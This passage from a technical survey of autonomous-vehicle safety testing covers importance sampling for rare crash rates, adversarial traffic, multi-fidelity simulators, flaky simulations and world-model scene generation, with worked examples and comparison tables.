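Suppose another vehicle cuts in closely in one encounter out of 10,000, and the tested car crashes in 10 percent of those cases and never otherwise. The crash rate is therefore 1 in 100,000. A tester who puts a close cut-in into half of all runs gives each crash a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 runs there are about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is also 1 in 100,000. Estimating the rate with a relative error of 10 percent takes about 1,900 runs this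 way, instead of ten million.

The variance of the estimate is

(1/N) × (Σ p(x)²I(x)/q(x) − μ²).

It is small if q is high for all the likely failures, and very large if q is far below p for some of them. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) explains that the ideal q contains only failures, in proportion to their real probability. Every weight would then equal μ, so a single run would give the exact answer. But constructing this q requires knowing μ and all the failures in advance. Delecki and colleagues trained their diffusion model to approximate this distribution.

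Putting a cut-in into every run would reduce the 1,900 runs to 900. However, q would then be zero for runs without a cut-in, so the estimate would leave out any crashes in those runs.

### The region that goes missing

A sampling plan can satisfy the condition for an unbiased estimate and still mislead almost everyone who uses it. Suppose the failures lie in two regions. Region A causes 8 crashes per million natural runs and region B causes 2, so the true rate is 10 per million. A tester who knows only about A draws half of the 10,000 runs from that region and, as a precaution, the other half from natural traffic.

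| Region | Chance that a run hits it | Expected hits in 10,000 runs | Weight of each crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5,000 | 0.000016 |
| B | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 2 |

In 99 out of 100 such tests, no run hits B, and the estimate is about 8 per million, with an apparent error of 1 percent and a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 7.8 to 8.2. In the remaining test, a single crash in B adds 200 per million, raising the estimate to about 208. The estimates average 10 per million, the correct rate, but nearly every tester gets a figure that is 20 percent too low and looks precise. The true relative error is about 200 percent.

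Arief, Bai and colleagues warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) that standard diagnostic checks may not reveal this problem. An earlier paper on their method, *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), gives a two-region example in which the measured error stays small while the estimate settles far below the true value.

A tester who knew about B could correct the estimate by moving 500 of the 5,000 runs from A to B, which would bring it near 10 per million with a true error of 1.1 percent. But the tester has to find B first, so importance sampling benefits from an earlier search with good failure-region coverage. A search that finds one failure in each region is a better starting point than one that finds hundreds in A alone.

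Arief and colleagues propose a two-stage method. First, a search collects passing and failing situations, and a neural network uses them to draw a boundary meant to enclose every failure. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of everything inside the boundary, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the network is poor, the bound is too high but still valid. This guarantee requires orthogonal monotonicity, which means that a failing situation must still fail if any of its parameters increases. Many driving parameters don't meet this condition. For example, a pedestrian who starts walking two seconds later may reach the car's path after the car has passed.

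Looking for every region can also waste effort. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues that finding them all may be impractical in large search spaces, and that the usual measure of efficiency is too strict about minor ones. If B caused 0.02 crashes per million, leaving it out would lower the estimate by 0.25%. It is reasonable to ignore a region known to cause so few crashes, but a small apparent error in the estimate does not show that a missing region causes few crashes.

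### Adversarial moves in natural traffic

Early applications to driving dealt with single manoeuvres. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) reports estimating a simulated car's crash rate from about 4,000 miles of driving instead of 47 million. The crash rate is harder to estimate for longer drives, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for every altered decision. If a poor choice of q raises the number of runs needed by 10 percent for each decision, 100 decisions raise it nearly 14,000-fold.

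Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, reduced this problem by altering very few decisions. They simulated motorway traffic using recorded human driving from Michigan. Every second, their program takes each possible manoeuvre of each nearby vehicle and multiplies its natural probability by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash with the tested car. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger, and all the others drive naturally. The challenger's manoeuvre comes from the mixture

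q = ε × natural probability + (1 − ε) × share of the challenger's total danger.

In the cut-in example, with ε = 0.5 and the cut-in as the only dangerous manoeuvre, q is about 0.5 and the weight is again 0.0002. The estimate is unbiased because the natural part keeps every natural manoeuvre possible. However, the natural part doesn't solve the problem of the missing region, because half the runs in the two-region example were natural too.

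The researchers tested two simulated cars on 400-metre drives and stopped testing when the confidence interval extended no more than 30 percent above or below the estimate.

| Tested car | Natural drives needed | Drives with adversarial moves | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 times |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 times |

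These factors are uncertain. When Feng and colleagues repeated the tests ten times with each of three values of ε, the average speed-up was between 240 and 385 times for the rule-based car and between 15,000 and 62,000 times for the other car. Even the smallest of these speed-ups reduced 19 hours of computing on 500 processor cores to about five minutes. The program altered fewer than 2 percent of the manoeuvres near the tested car.

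When checked against long simulations of natural traffic, the method's estimates agreed within the chosen precision overall and, for the learned car, for each of five accident types. But a margin of 30 percent is wide enough to hide a missing region. In the two-region example, an estimate of 8 per million would pass this check even though the true rate is 10.

Another concern is that the program predicts danger with the same standard models of following and lane changing that the rule-based car was built from, which should have made that car's crashes easy to predict. The learned car was not built from these models, yet it had the larger speed-up, so the method does not seem to need a close match between the program's models and the car, at least on a motorway.

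### Learning when to challenge the car

A fixed ε works poorly on longer drives because the weight of a run can grow very large. With ε = 0.5, the weight roughly doubles each time the challenger drives normally at a dangerous moment, so after ten such moments it is about 1,000. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) instead trained a neural network to choose the probability of an adversarial move at each moment. If that probability is 1 percent, ten normal choices raise the weight by only about 10 percent.

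The network learns by trial and error, with a penalty for crashes that add a lot to the variance of the estimate. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because few moments of a drive affect whether the car crashes. The "dense" version learns only from those moments, and in one experiment it discarded 99.3 percent of all time steps.

The researchers first trained the network on traffic that it controlled itself, which caused it to miss crashes and made the resulting estimate too low. If the network never made a certain move, the training data contained no crashes caused by that move, so the network received no penalty for leaving the move out. The researchers therefore collected the training data with a separate, fixed policy that made an adversarial move with 1 percent probability at dangerous moments.

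With this change, estimating the crash rate for 400-metre drives on a two-lane motorway took 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips on three lanes, the number fell from 1.7 million to 1,800. These figures leave out the training, which ran on 500 processor cores. The trained traffic was also about 1,000 times faster than natural traffic for a second car model without retraining, so several systems can share the same training.

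Feng and colleagues again compared their results with natural traffic, this time using 234 million drives. The overall crash rate, crash types, impact speeds and near misses all matched within the precision of the test. This check is thorough by the field's standards, but at the measured rate, 234 million drives contain only about 37 crashes. A kind of crash that makes up 2 percent of the total has nearly a 50 percent chance of not appearing in the natural drives.

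They also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two tracks in Michigan, with simulated vehicles around it. The estimates reached the required precision after 156 tests on a motorway loop and 117 on an urban course. They calculate that testing in natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track, over 100,000 times as many. Nobody could run that many tests to check the result, and the researchers had simplified the traffic models to make the experiment manageable. The track tests therefore show that the method works with a physical car, but give little evidence that the estimated crash rates were right.

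### Autoware on simulated city streets

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a recent version of the method to city driving and gives the simulated drivers human errors. At any moment, a driver may briefly overlook one of the six nearest vehicles. The researchers adjust the error probabilities until the simulated crash types match real statistics. They describe a mixture of natural and dangerous behaviour like the one from 2021, but their printed formula omits the natural part and sets ε to 3,000. The formula therefore does not show how much natural behaviour remains.

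*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a newer Autoware system, Autoware.Universe, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The copy has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts, and the tests assumed daylight and dry weather. The paper reports that the software crashed 3,010 times per million miles, or once every 332 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles.

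Importance sampling is hardly necessary at such a high crash rate, because Autoware.Universe would have about 100 crashes in 33,000 miles of natural simulated traffic, enough to estimate the rate with a relative error of 10 percent. A car as safe as a human driver would need 33 million miles for the same precision. The result is strong evidence that the software is unsafe in this simulation, but a much safer system would be a harder test of the method.

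The simulations also revealed a fault nobody had been looking for. The software could not get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly. Its developers fixed this after the researchers reported it, so the published crash rate does not describe the corrected software.

Liu and colleagues balance coverage and criticality in a pass/fail test that doesn't estimate a crash rate. They divide each of 14 driving tasks into levels of risk, leave out trivial and unavoidable cases, and place more tests where the risk is higher. A pass counts as evidence that the car would pass similar cases, but over a smaller range if the tested case is hard. For cut-ins, they measure risk by how hard the car has to brake, compared with how people braked in recorded cut-ins.

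Autoware.Universe passed six of the 14 tasks. It hit the pedestrian in 79 percent of the cases where someone crossed the road away from a crosswalk. This percentage is not a crash rate, because the tests do not include such crossings in proportion to how often they happen in real traffic. The passes are also weaker evidence than they look if the software handles one case well and a similar one badly. Li and colleagues found that most of the autopilots they tested could pass a hard case and still fail an easier one.

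### Cross-entropy and splitting

A tester who doesn't know where the failures are can adjust the sampling during the test. The cross-entropy method works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of situations from natural traffic and run them.
2. Keep the most dangerous tenth, for example those with the smallest distances.
3. Fit a new sampling distribution to these, with weights that correct for how they were drawn.
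4. Draw the next batch from the new distribution, and repeat until many runs end in a crash.
5. Draw a final batch and calculate the weighted crash rate.

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, divides a rare crash into more common steps. Suppose one run in ten comes within ten metres of another vehicle, one in ten of those comes within five metres, and so on for five levels, the last of which is a crash. Multiplying the five probabilities gives an estimated crash probability of 1 in 100,000 per run. At each level, the program copies the runs that got that far and varies them to see which get closer to a crash.

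The table compares budgets for a crash rate of 1 in 100,000 and a relative error of 10 percent. The budget for the cross-entropy method is based on five rounds of 1,000 runs and a final distribution as good as the one in the cut-in example. The budget for splitting is based on independent runs at each level. Copies of the same run usually aren't independent, so the real budget would be higher.

| Method | Runs | Time at 30 s a run |
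|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 10 million | 9.5 years |
| Importance sampling, cut-in example | 1,900 | 16 hours |
| Cross-entropy | about 7,000 | 2.4 days |
| Splitting | about 22,500 | 8 days |

Both adaptive methods can miss a failure region early. If the most dangerous tenth of the first batch lies entirely near region A, later batches will concentrate there. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three failure regions in which adaptive sampling easily misses the third. Its remedy is a sampling distribution with heavier tails, which draws unusual situations more often. This makes finding the third region more likely but does not guarantee it.

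*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* explains that adaptive sampling can also get stuck before it reaches any failures if it neglects unlikely situations that lead to more dangerous ones. The practitioners Song and colleagues consulted already used techniques like splitting, but saw search spaces with many parameters as their main limitation.

### When the traffic model is wrong

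Every method in the table takes the natural probabilities from a traffic model. If the model assumes that close cut-ins happen in one encounter out of 10,000 but the real figure is three, the car in the earlier example crashes three times as often as estimated. Ten million plain runs would not reveal the error, and nor would 1,900 weighted ones, because the 10 percent margin covers only chance variation in the simulation. Li and colleagues criticise studies that report failure rates without evidence that their results reflect the real world.

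A wrong frequency is fairly easy to correct. A tester who has saved the runs can reweight them using new traffic data and recalculate the crash rate without new simulations. This works as long as the original sample included enough of the situations that turn out to be more common.

Wrong behaviour is harder to correct. The simulated human drivers at Mcity had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00, but partly because their errors were tuned to crash statistics, which mostly describe people driving among other people. Autoware.Universe over-reacted in 81 percent of the cut-in tests, and Liu and colleagues note that braking earlier or harder than other drivers expect can cause rear-end collisions. How often this happens depends on how people follow a car that brakes for no obvious reason, and recordings of ordinary traffic contain few examples. A traffic model could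 therefore predict the human crash rate correctly and still be wrong about the self-driving car's.

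## Emergency braking and lane changes: making each test cheaper

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs a tester needs. A tester can also reduce the time each test takes, for example by using a simpler simulator, predicting the result, or simulating only the dangerous part of a drive. If more tests fit into the same hours, the tester may not have to give up as much coverage to look for critical scenarios.

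### Learning when a simple simulator is enough

*SimFusion*, by Sorokin and colleagues, uses a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one in the same search. It covers three scenarios. In the first, the car has to brake by itself for a crossing pedestrian, and in the second, a slower car cuts in from the left lane. Both use Autoware Mini, a small version of Autoware, as the driving software and CARLA as the detailed simulator. The third is a motorway lane change in BeamNG with FrenetiX, an open-source motion planner. Each detailed simulator has a simple counterpart.

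Before the search, the program learns where the two simulators agree:

1. The researchers run a sample of scenarios in both simulators, 592 in total, and record whether the verdicts match.
2. A classifier learns to predict the probability of agreement from a scenario's parameters. For the braking scenario, it looks at the seven most similar scenarios in the sample.
3. The researchers set a threshold of 0.8. If the seven neighbours have equal votes, at least six must be cases of agreement, because five out of seven is only 71 percent.

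NSGA-II then generates scenarios as usual. The program runs a scenario in the fast simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise. Scores from both simulators go into the same ranking. Afterwards, the researchers take the failures found in the fast simulator, rerun them in the detailed one, and count only those that recur.

The simulators agreed on 78.5 percent of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 percent for FrenetiX, nearly always because the car passed in both. Only 1.7 percent of scenarios failed in both, so a failure in one simulator usually did not occur in the other. The simple simulator is therefore useful for screening out safe scenarios but poor at finding failures. Used alone, it completed 663 braking tests in three hours and found only 17 confirmed failures.

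### More failures from about as many tests

Sorokin and colleagues compared *SimFusion* with two other methods that also used NSGA-II. One ran every test in the detailed simulator. The other was surrogate-assisted search, in which a model trained on detailed runs predicts a new scenario's fitness scores. The program adds a margin equal to the model's average error on either side of each prediction. If all values in that range would pass, or all would fail, it accepts the prediction and skips the detailed run.

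Suppose a run fails when the car comes within 1 metre of the pedestrian, and the margin is 0.8 metres. A prediction of 3 metres gives a range of 2.2 to 3.8, which is entirely above 1 metre, so the program skips the simulation. A prediction of 1.5 metres gives a range of 0.7 to 2.3, which includes distances that would count as a failure, so the program runs the simulation.

Each method searched each scenario six times, with three hours per search for braking, two and a half hours for the cut-in and six hours for the lane change. The test and failure counts are averages per search.

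| Scenario | Method | Tests | Confirmed failures | Coverage of failure clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | Detailed simulator | 360 | 76 | 60% |
| Braking | Surrogate-assisted | 310 | 164 | 11% |
| Braking | SimFusion | 410 | 247 | 94% |
| Cut-in | Detailed simulator | 320 | 129 | 83% |
| Cut-in | Surrogate-assisted | 825 | 88 | 17% |
| Cut-in | SimFusion | 305 | 177 | 100% |
| Lane change | Detailed simulator | 70 | 16 | 77% |
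| Lane change | Surrogate-assisted | 267 | 37 | 55% |
| Lane change | SimFusion | 118 | 44 | 88% |

Averaged over the three scenarios, *SimFusion* found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as surrogate-assisted search. Compared with the detailed simulator, it found 1.4 times as many in the cut-in, 2.7 times as many in the lane change and 3.2 times as many in braking.

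Using less compute per test explains only part of this gain. In the braking scenario, *SimFusion* ran 14 percent more tests than the detailed simulator but found more than three times as many failures. In the cut-in, it ran slightly fewer tests because 72 percent of them still went to the detailed simulator. The share of tests that failed changed more, rising from about a fifth to 60 percent in braking and from 40 to 58 percent in the cut-in. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the two simulators score scenarios differently, so a search that uses both can find failures that a search in one would miss.

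The learned classifier also contributed less than the mixture of simulators. *SimFusion* beat a version that chose the simulator at random by 17 percent for Autoware Mini and 22 percent for FrenetiX. In the lane change, the random version would therefore have found about 36 failures per search, still more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone. This weakens the researchers' conclusion that the gains come from learning when the simulators agree.

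### Many failures in few clusters

As in the tests of vision-language models, coverage here is the share of pooled failure clusters that each method reached. Sorokin and colleagues clustered the failing runs by features such as the minimum distance, the car's speed and its hardest braking.

The surrogate method's braking results are an extreme case of high criticality with low coverage. In six searches it found 984 failures, more than twice the detailed simulator's 457, but it reached only 11 percent of the clusters, or kinds of crash, compared with the simulator's 60 percent.

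The experiment does not establish why. Skipped runs are a likely cause in the cut-in test. The surrogate method got through 825 scenarios in the time the detailed simulator needed for 320, so it must have skipped more than half of them. If the training data contain no failures of some kind, the model will tend to predict a pass where such failures would occur. The program then skips the run, so no simulation corrects the prediction. The margin is also narrow. If the model's errors are normally distributed, the true score lies outside it about 42 percent of the time.

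For emergency braking, the method evaluated only 310 scenarios, so it probably skipped few. But a few wrong predictions may have been enough to narrow the search. NSGA-II keeps the scenarios with the best scores as parents, so a scenario wrongly predicted to be dangerous could stay in the population for many rounds and fill it with similar offspring.

Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues (2026) encountered a related problem in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*. Their program saves time by lowering the simulator's frame rate, for example from 60 to 10 frames per second, when a surrogate model predicts that this will hardly change the result. The standard form of the method relied too heavily on low-frame-rate runs early in the search and settled on misleading solutions. They therefore made the program use the full frame rate in a random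 share of tests. With this change, it was up to 16.8 percent more efficient than a similar search that always used the full frame rate. Surrogate-assisted search could similarly simulate a random share of the scenarios it would otherwise skip.

*SimFusion*'s own coverage percentages should be treated with caution because they are consistent with as few as six clusters in the cut-in and nine in the lane change. If so, it covered just one more cluster than the detailed simulator in each scenario. The braking result is stronger, but most of the failures *SimFusion* found in that scenario came from a few clusters. On a scale where 100 means that a method's failures are evenly divided among clusters, *SimFusion* scored 43 and the detailed simulator 80.

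### What the learning costs

Collecting the training data for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours. Dividing that time among six braking searches raises the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds. The surrogate method averaged 99 seconds, including its own training.

If a tester runs only one search, the full 7.4 hours count toward it. *SimFusion* then takes about 152 seconds per failure, slightly more than the 142 seconds of the detailed simulator, which needs no training. With two searches, the time per failure falls to 98 seconds. These times exclude the reruns that confirm the fast simulator's failures. As with the drone surrogate, a new version of the software under test may also require new training data.

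The fast simulator also misses some failures. When the researchers reran a sample of the tests that had passed there, 20 percent of the braking tests and 16 percent of the lane changes failed in the detailed simulator. *SimFusion* ran about 170 braking tests per search in the fast simulator. If nearly all of them passed, *SimFusion* missed about 34 failures per search, compared with the 247 it found. A developer looking for faults to fix can accept that loss, but someone judging whether the car is safe cannot treat those passes as equal to passes in the detailed simulator.

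### Restarting a drive just before a near miss

Most of a simulated drive is uneventful, but it takes up simulation time all the same. Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, save that time by reusing drives that ended without a collision. Their tool, Foresee, works as follows:

1. It records the position, speed and direction of every road user during a complete drive.
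2. It finds the moments when another vehicle came within 10 metres of the tested car or a pedestrian came within 50.
3. It ranks these moments by risk. It looks for road users who crossed the car's path, and for others who would have come within 2 metres if the car had moved slightly differently.
4. It cuts out ten seconds around each of the riskiest moments, up to four per drive.
5. It creates four variants of each clip by swapping the nearest road user for a different model or giving the nearest vehicle a random steering angle, then simulates them.

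The researchers tested two learned driving systems in CARLA, InterFuser on 103 routes and TransFuser on 111. Each system had already completed its routes without an infraction. They compared Foresee with a random choice of moments and with SelfOracle, a neural network that rates a moment as risky when the camera image is unfamiliar. The table gives the average number of collisions over three repetitions.

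| Choice of moments | InterFuser | TransFuser | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33 | 21 | 53 |
| SelfOracle | 65 | 23 | 88 |
| Foresee | 94 | 28 | 122 |

Foresee found 129 percent more collisions than random choice, but most of the gain came from InterFuser. The gain on TransFuser was 37 percent, which was small compared with the variation in the results.

The researchers also tested InterFuser around every second of every drive, which took 66.5 hours and produced 233 collisions. Foresee found 40 percent as many in 6.4 hours, about a tenth of the time. This makes it an efficient way to look for faults, although it missed many of the collisions that the full search found.

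Comparing the method with a simpler ranking shows what the forecast contributes. The simpler ranking doesn't predict whose paths might cross. It takes moments when another road user is close enough, in order of appearance, again up to a maximum of four per drive.

| System | Ranking | Moments tested | Collisions | Collisions per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | Nearness only | 335 | 30 | 2.2 |
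| InterFuser | Full forecast | 274 | 93 | 8.5 |
| TransFuser | Nearness only | 384 | 34 | 2.2 |
| TransFuser | Full forecast | 179 | 28 | 3.9 |

On InterFuser, the full forecast was better in every respect. On TransFuser, the simpler ranking found six more collisions but used more than twice as many tests. The forecast is therefore the better choice when testing time is short. If there is enough time to test every close encounter, the simpler ranking may find collisions that the forecast filters out.

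Foresee's collisions were mostly of one type. About 74 percent were side collisions with other vehicles, compared with 63 percent for random choice and 44 percent for SelfOracle. This may be partly due to how Foresee changes the clips. Naziri and colleagues describe the changes as small, but the nearest vehicle can be given any random steering angle the simulator accepts, so it may swerve into the tested car. Some of the collisions could therefore be what Li and colleagues call false rejection, in which the car had no safe option.

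### Twenty tests from 2,295 crashes

Tests with real vehicles are so expensive that testers can run only a few. Organisations such as Euro NCAP therefore use a fixed set of scenarios that experts design partly from accident data. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, automate the choice of scenarios for a budget of 20 tests. Real-world testing motivates their work, but they tried the method only in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator, on a simple rule-based driving policy.

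They started with 2,295 crashes of automated vehicles reported to NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Removing those with a redacted description left 1,911. They then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning left or right, because the simulator could easily reproduce these movements. That left 235, about a tenth of the original number.

An algorithm sorted the 235 crashes into 20 groups by road type, both vehicles' movements, the presence of roadworks and the written description. For each group, a language model wrote a short account of a typical crash, turned it into simulator settings and adjusted them to bring the vehicles closer together. The method thus covers the kinds of crash first and then makes each test more critical.

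Running one test per group gives rare kinds of crash more weight than their frequency would. Only nine of the 235 crashes happened at roadworks, so a random draw of 20 would include at least one of them only a little more than half the time. The grouping assigned three of the 20 tests to roadworks, where the driving policy did worst. All four scenarios that led to a collision before any adjustment contained roadworks, although in one the language model had added them by mistake. The policy often hit the traffic cones but generally kept its distance from vehicles travelling straight ahead.

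The other tests were less demanding. Of the 16 scenarios that went on to adjustment, only one ended with a gap under 3 metres. With so few tests, Parashar and Fan mostly got one moderate example of each kind of crash, so a pass is weak evidence of how the policy would handle a harder version. They suggest using the 20 scenarios as starting points for a search, which would require a larger budget.

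The crash records also limit what the tests can cover. Only 14 of the 25 combinations of road, movement and roadworks that Parashar and Fan considered appear among the 235 crashes. A missing combination may be safe, or automated vehicles may rarely have encountered it. The records don't show which, because they list crashes but not how often each situation occurred. The filtering adds further gaps by removing some crashes, such as those in which a vehicle was reversing.

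A new system can also fail where its predecessors did not. The aircraft collision-avoidance systems ACAS X and TCAS each had near collisions in encounters that the other resolved. Tests based only on TCAS's record would have missed the encounters where only ACAS X failed. Crash records are therefore a good source of known dangers for a small test set, but the set also needs some tests that target what is new about the system.

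### Running the same test ten times

All these savings assume that one run gives a reliable result. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) checked this by running random tests ten times each with identical settings and counting how many passed in some runs and failed in others. The number varied with the safety requirement, such as staying in lane or keeping a safe distance, so the table gives a range.

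| Driving software and simulator | Tests with changing verdicts | Time for ten runs of one test |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA's built-in driver | 4–16% | 15 minutes |
| Pylot in CARLA | 0–6% | 56 minutes |
| TransFuser in CARLA | 0–40% | 2 hours |
| BeamNG's built-in driver, with traffic | 22–74% | 20 minutes |
| BeamNG's built-in driver, empty road | 1% | 10 minutes |

The simulators' physics calculations and small timing differences can change what the driving software receives from run to run. In Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, 31.3 percent of 128 CARLA scenarios produced different numbers of safety violations over ten runs. MetaDrive produced no such differences. At about five minutes per run, the ten runs of every CARLA scenario took around 107 hours, compared with 11 for a single run of each.

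Such changes could also cause errors in *SimFusion*. If CARLA's verdict varies between runs, a disagreement with the simple simulator may be due to chance. Sorokin and colleagues saw little sign of this in preliminary runs, and they reran scenarios that gave inconsistent results.

Discarding unstable tests would lose real failures. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 unstable tests and found only one with a physically impossible event, in which the streets disappeared. In most of the others, the car behaved plausibly in every run, but its collisions, stops or steering differed between runs.

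Repeating every test takes a lot of simulation time, though. Amini and colleagues ran 1,000 Pylot tests once each and found 19 in which the car came too close to another vehicle. When they ran each test ten times and kept the worst result, they found 66. The 9,000 extra runs represent about 35 days of simulation at Pylot's average speed. Had those runs been used for new tests, the original rate of 19 per 1,000 would have produced about 190 failing tests in total. Someone who only wants to find failures should therefore use most of the budget on new scenarios.

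Repeats are more useful for deciding whether a particular scenario is safe. If the car hits the pedestrian in 30 percent of runs, the tester needs nine runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one collision. Giving every scenario nine runs would reduce the 360-run pedestrian budget to 40 scenarios. The tester could instead run 270 scenarios once and use the other 90 runs to repeat the ten most critical nine times each. This plan would still miss a dangerous scenario that looked safe in its only run.

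Amini and colleagues use a classifier to choose which tests to repeat. It predicts from the settings and the first result whether a test is unstable, and the program stops repeating a test once its results look stable. This cut the number of runs from 10,000 to between about 3,600 and 4,400, but the worst cases it found were less severe than those found by running every test ten times.

Another option is to run each test in two simulators and trust the results on which they agree. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a tool that prioritizes tests on which the simulators agree, because these should be less likely to be unstable. This approach adds runs to make the results more reliable, whereas *SimFusion* uses expected agreement to avoid detailed runs.

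Unstable results also make failures slower to debug. Engineers often shorten a failing test by removing parts and checking whether the failure still occurs. If a shortened test passes once, they can't tell whether the removed part was needed to cause the failure or the test passed by chance. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) note that repeating every shortened version would multiply the testing time. Their faster methods try removals first, repeat runs only when a result needs confirmation, and return to an earlier version if the failure has disappeared. They evaluated these methods on a lift control system, a wheeled robot and a robot arm. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because removing irrelevant parts removed some of the chance variation.

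## Driving scenes generated by AI: which failures count and when to stop

The simulators CARLA and BeamNG compute each scene from hand-built roads, vehicles and physics. A driving world model is a neural network that learns from recordings of real traffic to generate what happens next, given what has happened so far and what the car does. A tester can describe a rainy street at dusk in a sentence instead of building it. But the model can generate crashes that could never happen on a road, and the tester has to remove these before counting failures.

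### Scenes that react to the car

The simulation platform DriveArena has three parts that work in a loop. A traffic program tracks the map, the routes and the other vehicles, and checks for collisions. A generative network called WorldDreamer turns this state into images from the car's cameras. The driving software under test uses the images to plan a path, and the traffic program then moves the vehicles accordingly before the loop repeats. If the car brakes earlier, the situation changes for the vehicles behind it, and the rest of the scene changes too.

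*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats a scenario as a family of possible runs. The tester fixes the map, route, starting state, weather, text prompt and rules for other road users, and a random seed determines the rest. A crash with one driving system may not recur with another, because the second system's driving leads to a different run.

Replaying recorded traffic is simpler, but *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that it inflates collision rates while under-counting the collisions that the tested car causes. For example, if the tested car slows down, a replayed vehicle behind it keeps to its recorded course and may hit the car.

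*AETHER* rebuilds a recorded drive as a 3D scene and renders it from new positions. The images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, so a crash may be due to a blurred image instead of the driving software. The tool therefore marks a step of a run as trusted only if the car is close enough to the recorded path and its heading is within 10 degrees of the recorded one. To set the distance limit, the researchers measure how well the driving software's own object detector works at increasing distances from the path. The limit is the largest distance at which the detector keeps a chosen share of its accuracy.

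This mark leaves out the accuracy lost on the recorded path itself. The detector in UniAD, a learned driving system, scored 0.380 on real images, 0.265 on rebuilt images viewed from the recorded path and 0.242 on those viewed from three metres to the side. The mark covers only the second drop, which is much smaller than the first.

Carmakers can also compare results from generated scenes with road tests. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that six versions of a driving model ranked the same way in generated scenes as in real vehicles. The correlations were −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking, and are presumably negative because one measure rises as the other falls. With only six versions, the 95 percent interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.24 to −0.99. Matching rankings also don't show that any particular generated crash could happen on the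 road.

### Artefacts and duplicates

An artefact is a failure that comes from the generator, the map or the simulated physics. For example, a car may make an emergency stop because the map has a gap in the road. A duplicate is a real failure that repeats a pattern the tester has already seen. The generator may also produce a scene that doesn't match the request, such as daytime traffic without pedestrians when the tester asked for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night.

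Even a low rate of artefacts can outnumber the real failures. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a model trained partly on accident videos so that it can generate collisions when they are imminent. On clips of routine driving from nuScenes, a set of driving recordings, neither this model nor the others tested generated collisions in more than 1 percent of cases. Even at 0.1 percent, 100,000 routine clips would contain about 100 false collisions. If the tested car really crashes once in 100,000 clips, about 99 percent of the crashes would be false.

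### Coverage requested, realised and valid

Cui and colleagues count coverage at three stages. Requested coverage is the set of conditions the tester asks for, realised coverage is the set that occurs in the runs, and valid coverage is the set with at least one plausible run that is neither an artefact nor a duplicate.

Suppose a tester requests 20 combinations of weather, road and traffic. Sixteen appear in the generated scenes, and 12 have valid runs. The realised share is 80 percent (16/20) and valid coverage is 60 percent (12/20), whereas counting prompts would give 100 percent.

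Their method, also called WM-Cov, then chooses which runs to keep as evidence. For a budget of B runs, it looks for the set that maximises

valid coverage + λ₁ × average risk + λ₂ × average realism − λ₃ × average artefact risk.

The tester chooses the three weights λ. In practice, the program picks runs one at a time by best score, subtracting points from runs that resemble those it has already picked.

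Cui and colleagues compared this with simpler rules on two collections of runs, choosing 100 from each. The first collection contains 1,219 events from a traffic simulator, including 230 valid failures and 690 artefacts. They built the second themselves to resemble the output of a world model. Neither collection came from DriveArena.

| Rule for choosing 100 runs | Simulator: coverage | Simulator: valid failures | Simulator: artefacts | Mixed: coverage | Mixed: valid failures | Mixed: failure kinds | Mixed: artefacts |
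|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24% | 15 | 55 | 47% | 71 | 5 | 7 |
| Highest risk | 9% | 100 | 0 | 41% | 61 | 6 | 25 |
| Highest realism | 15% | 100 | 0 | 32% | 70 | 3 | 0 |
| Most coverage | 24% | 17 | 58 | 51% | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| WM-Cov | 23% | 99 | 0 | 49% | 76 | 6 | 0 |

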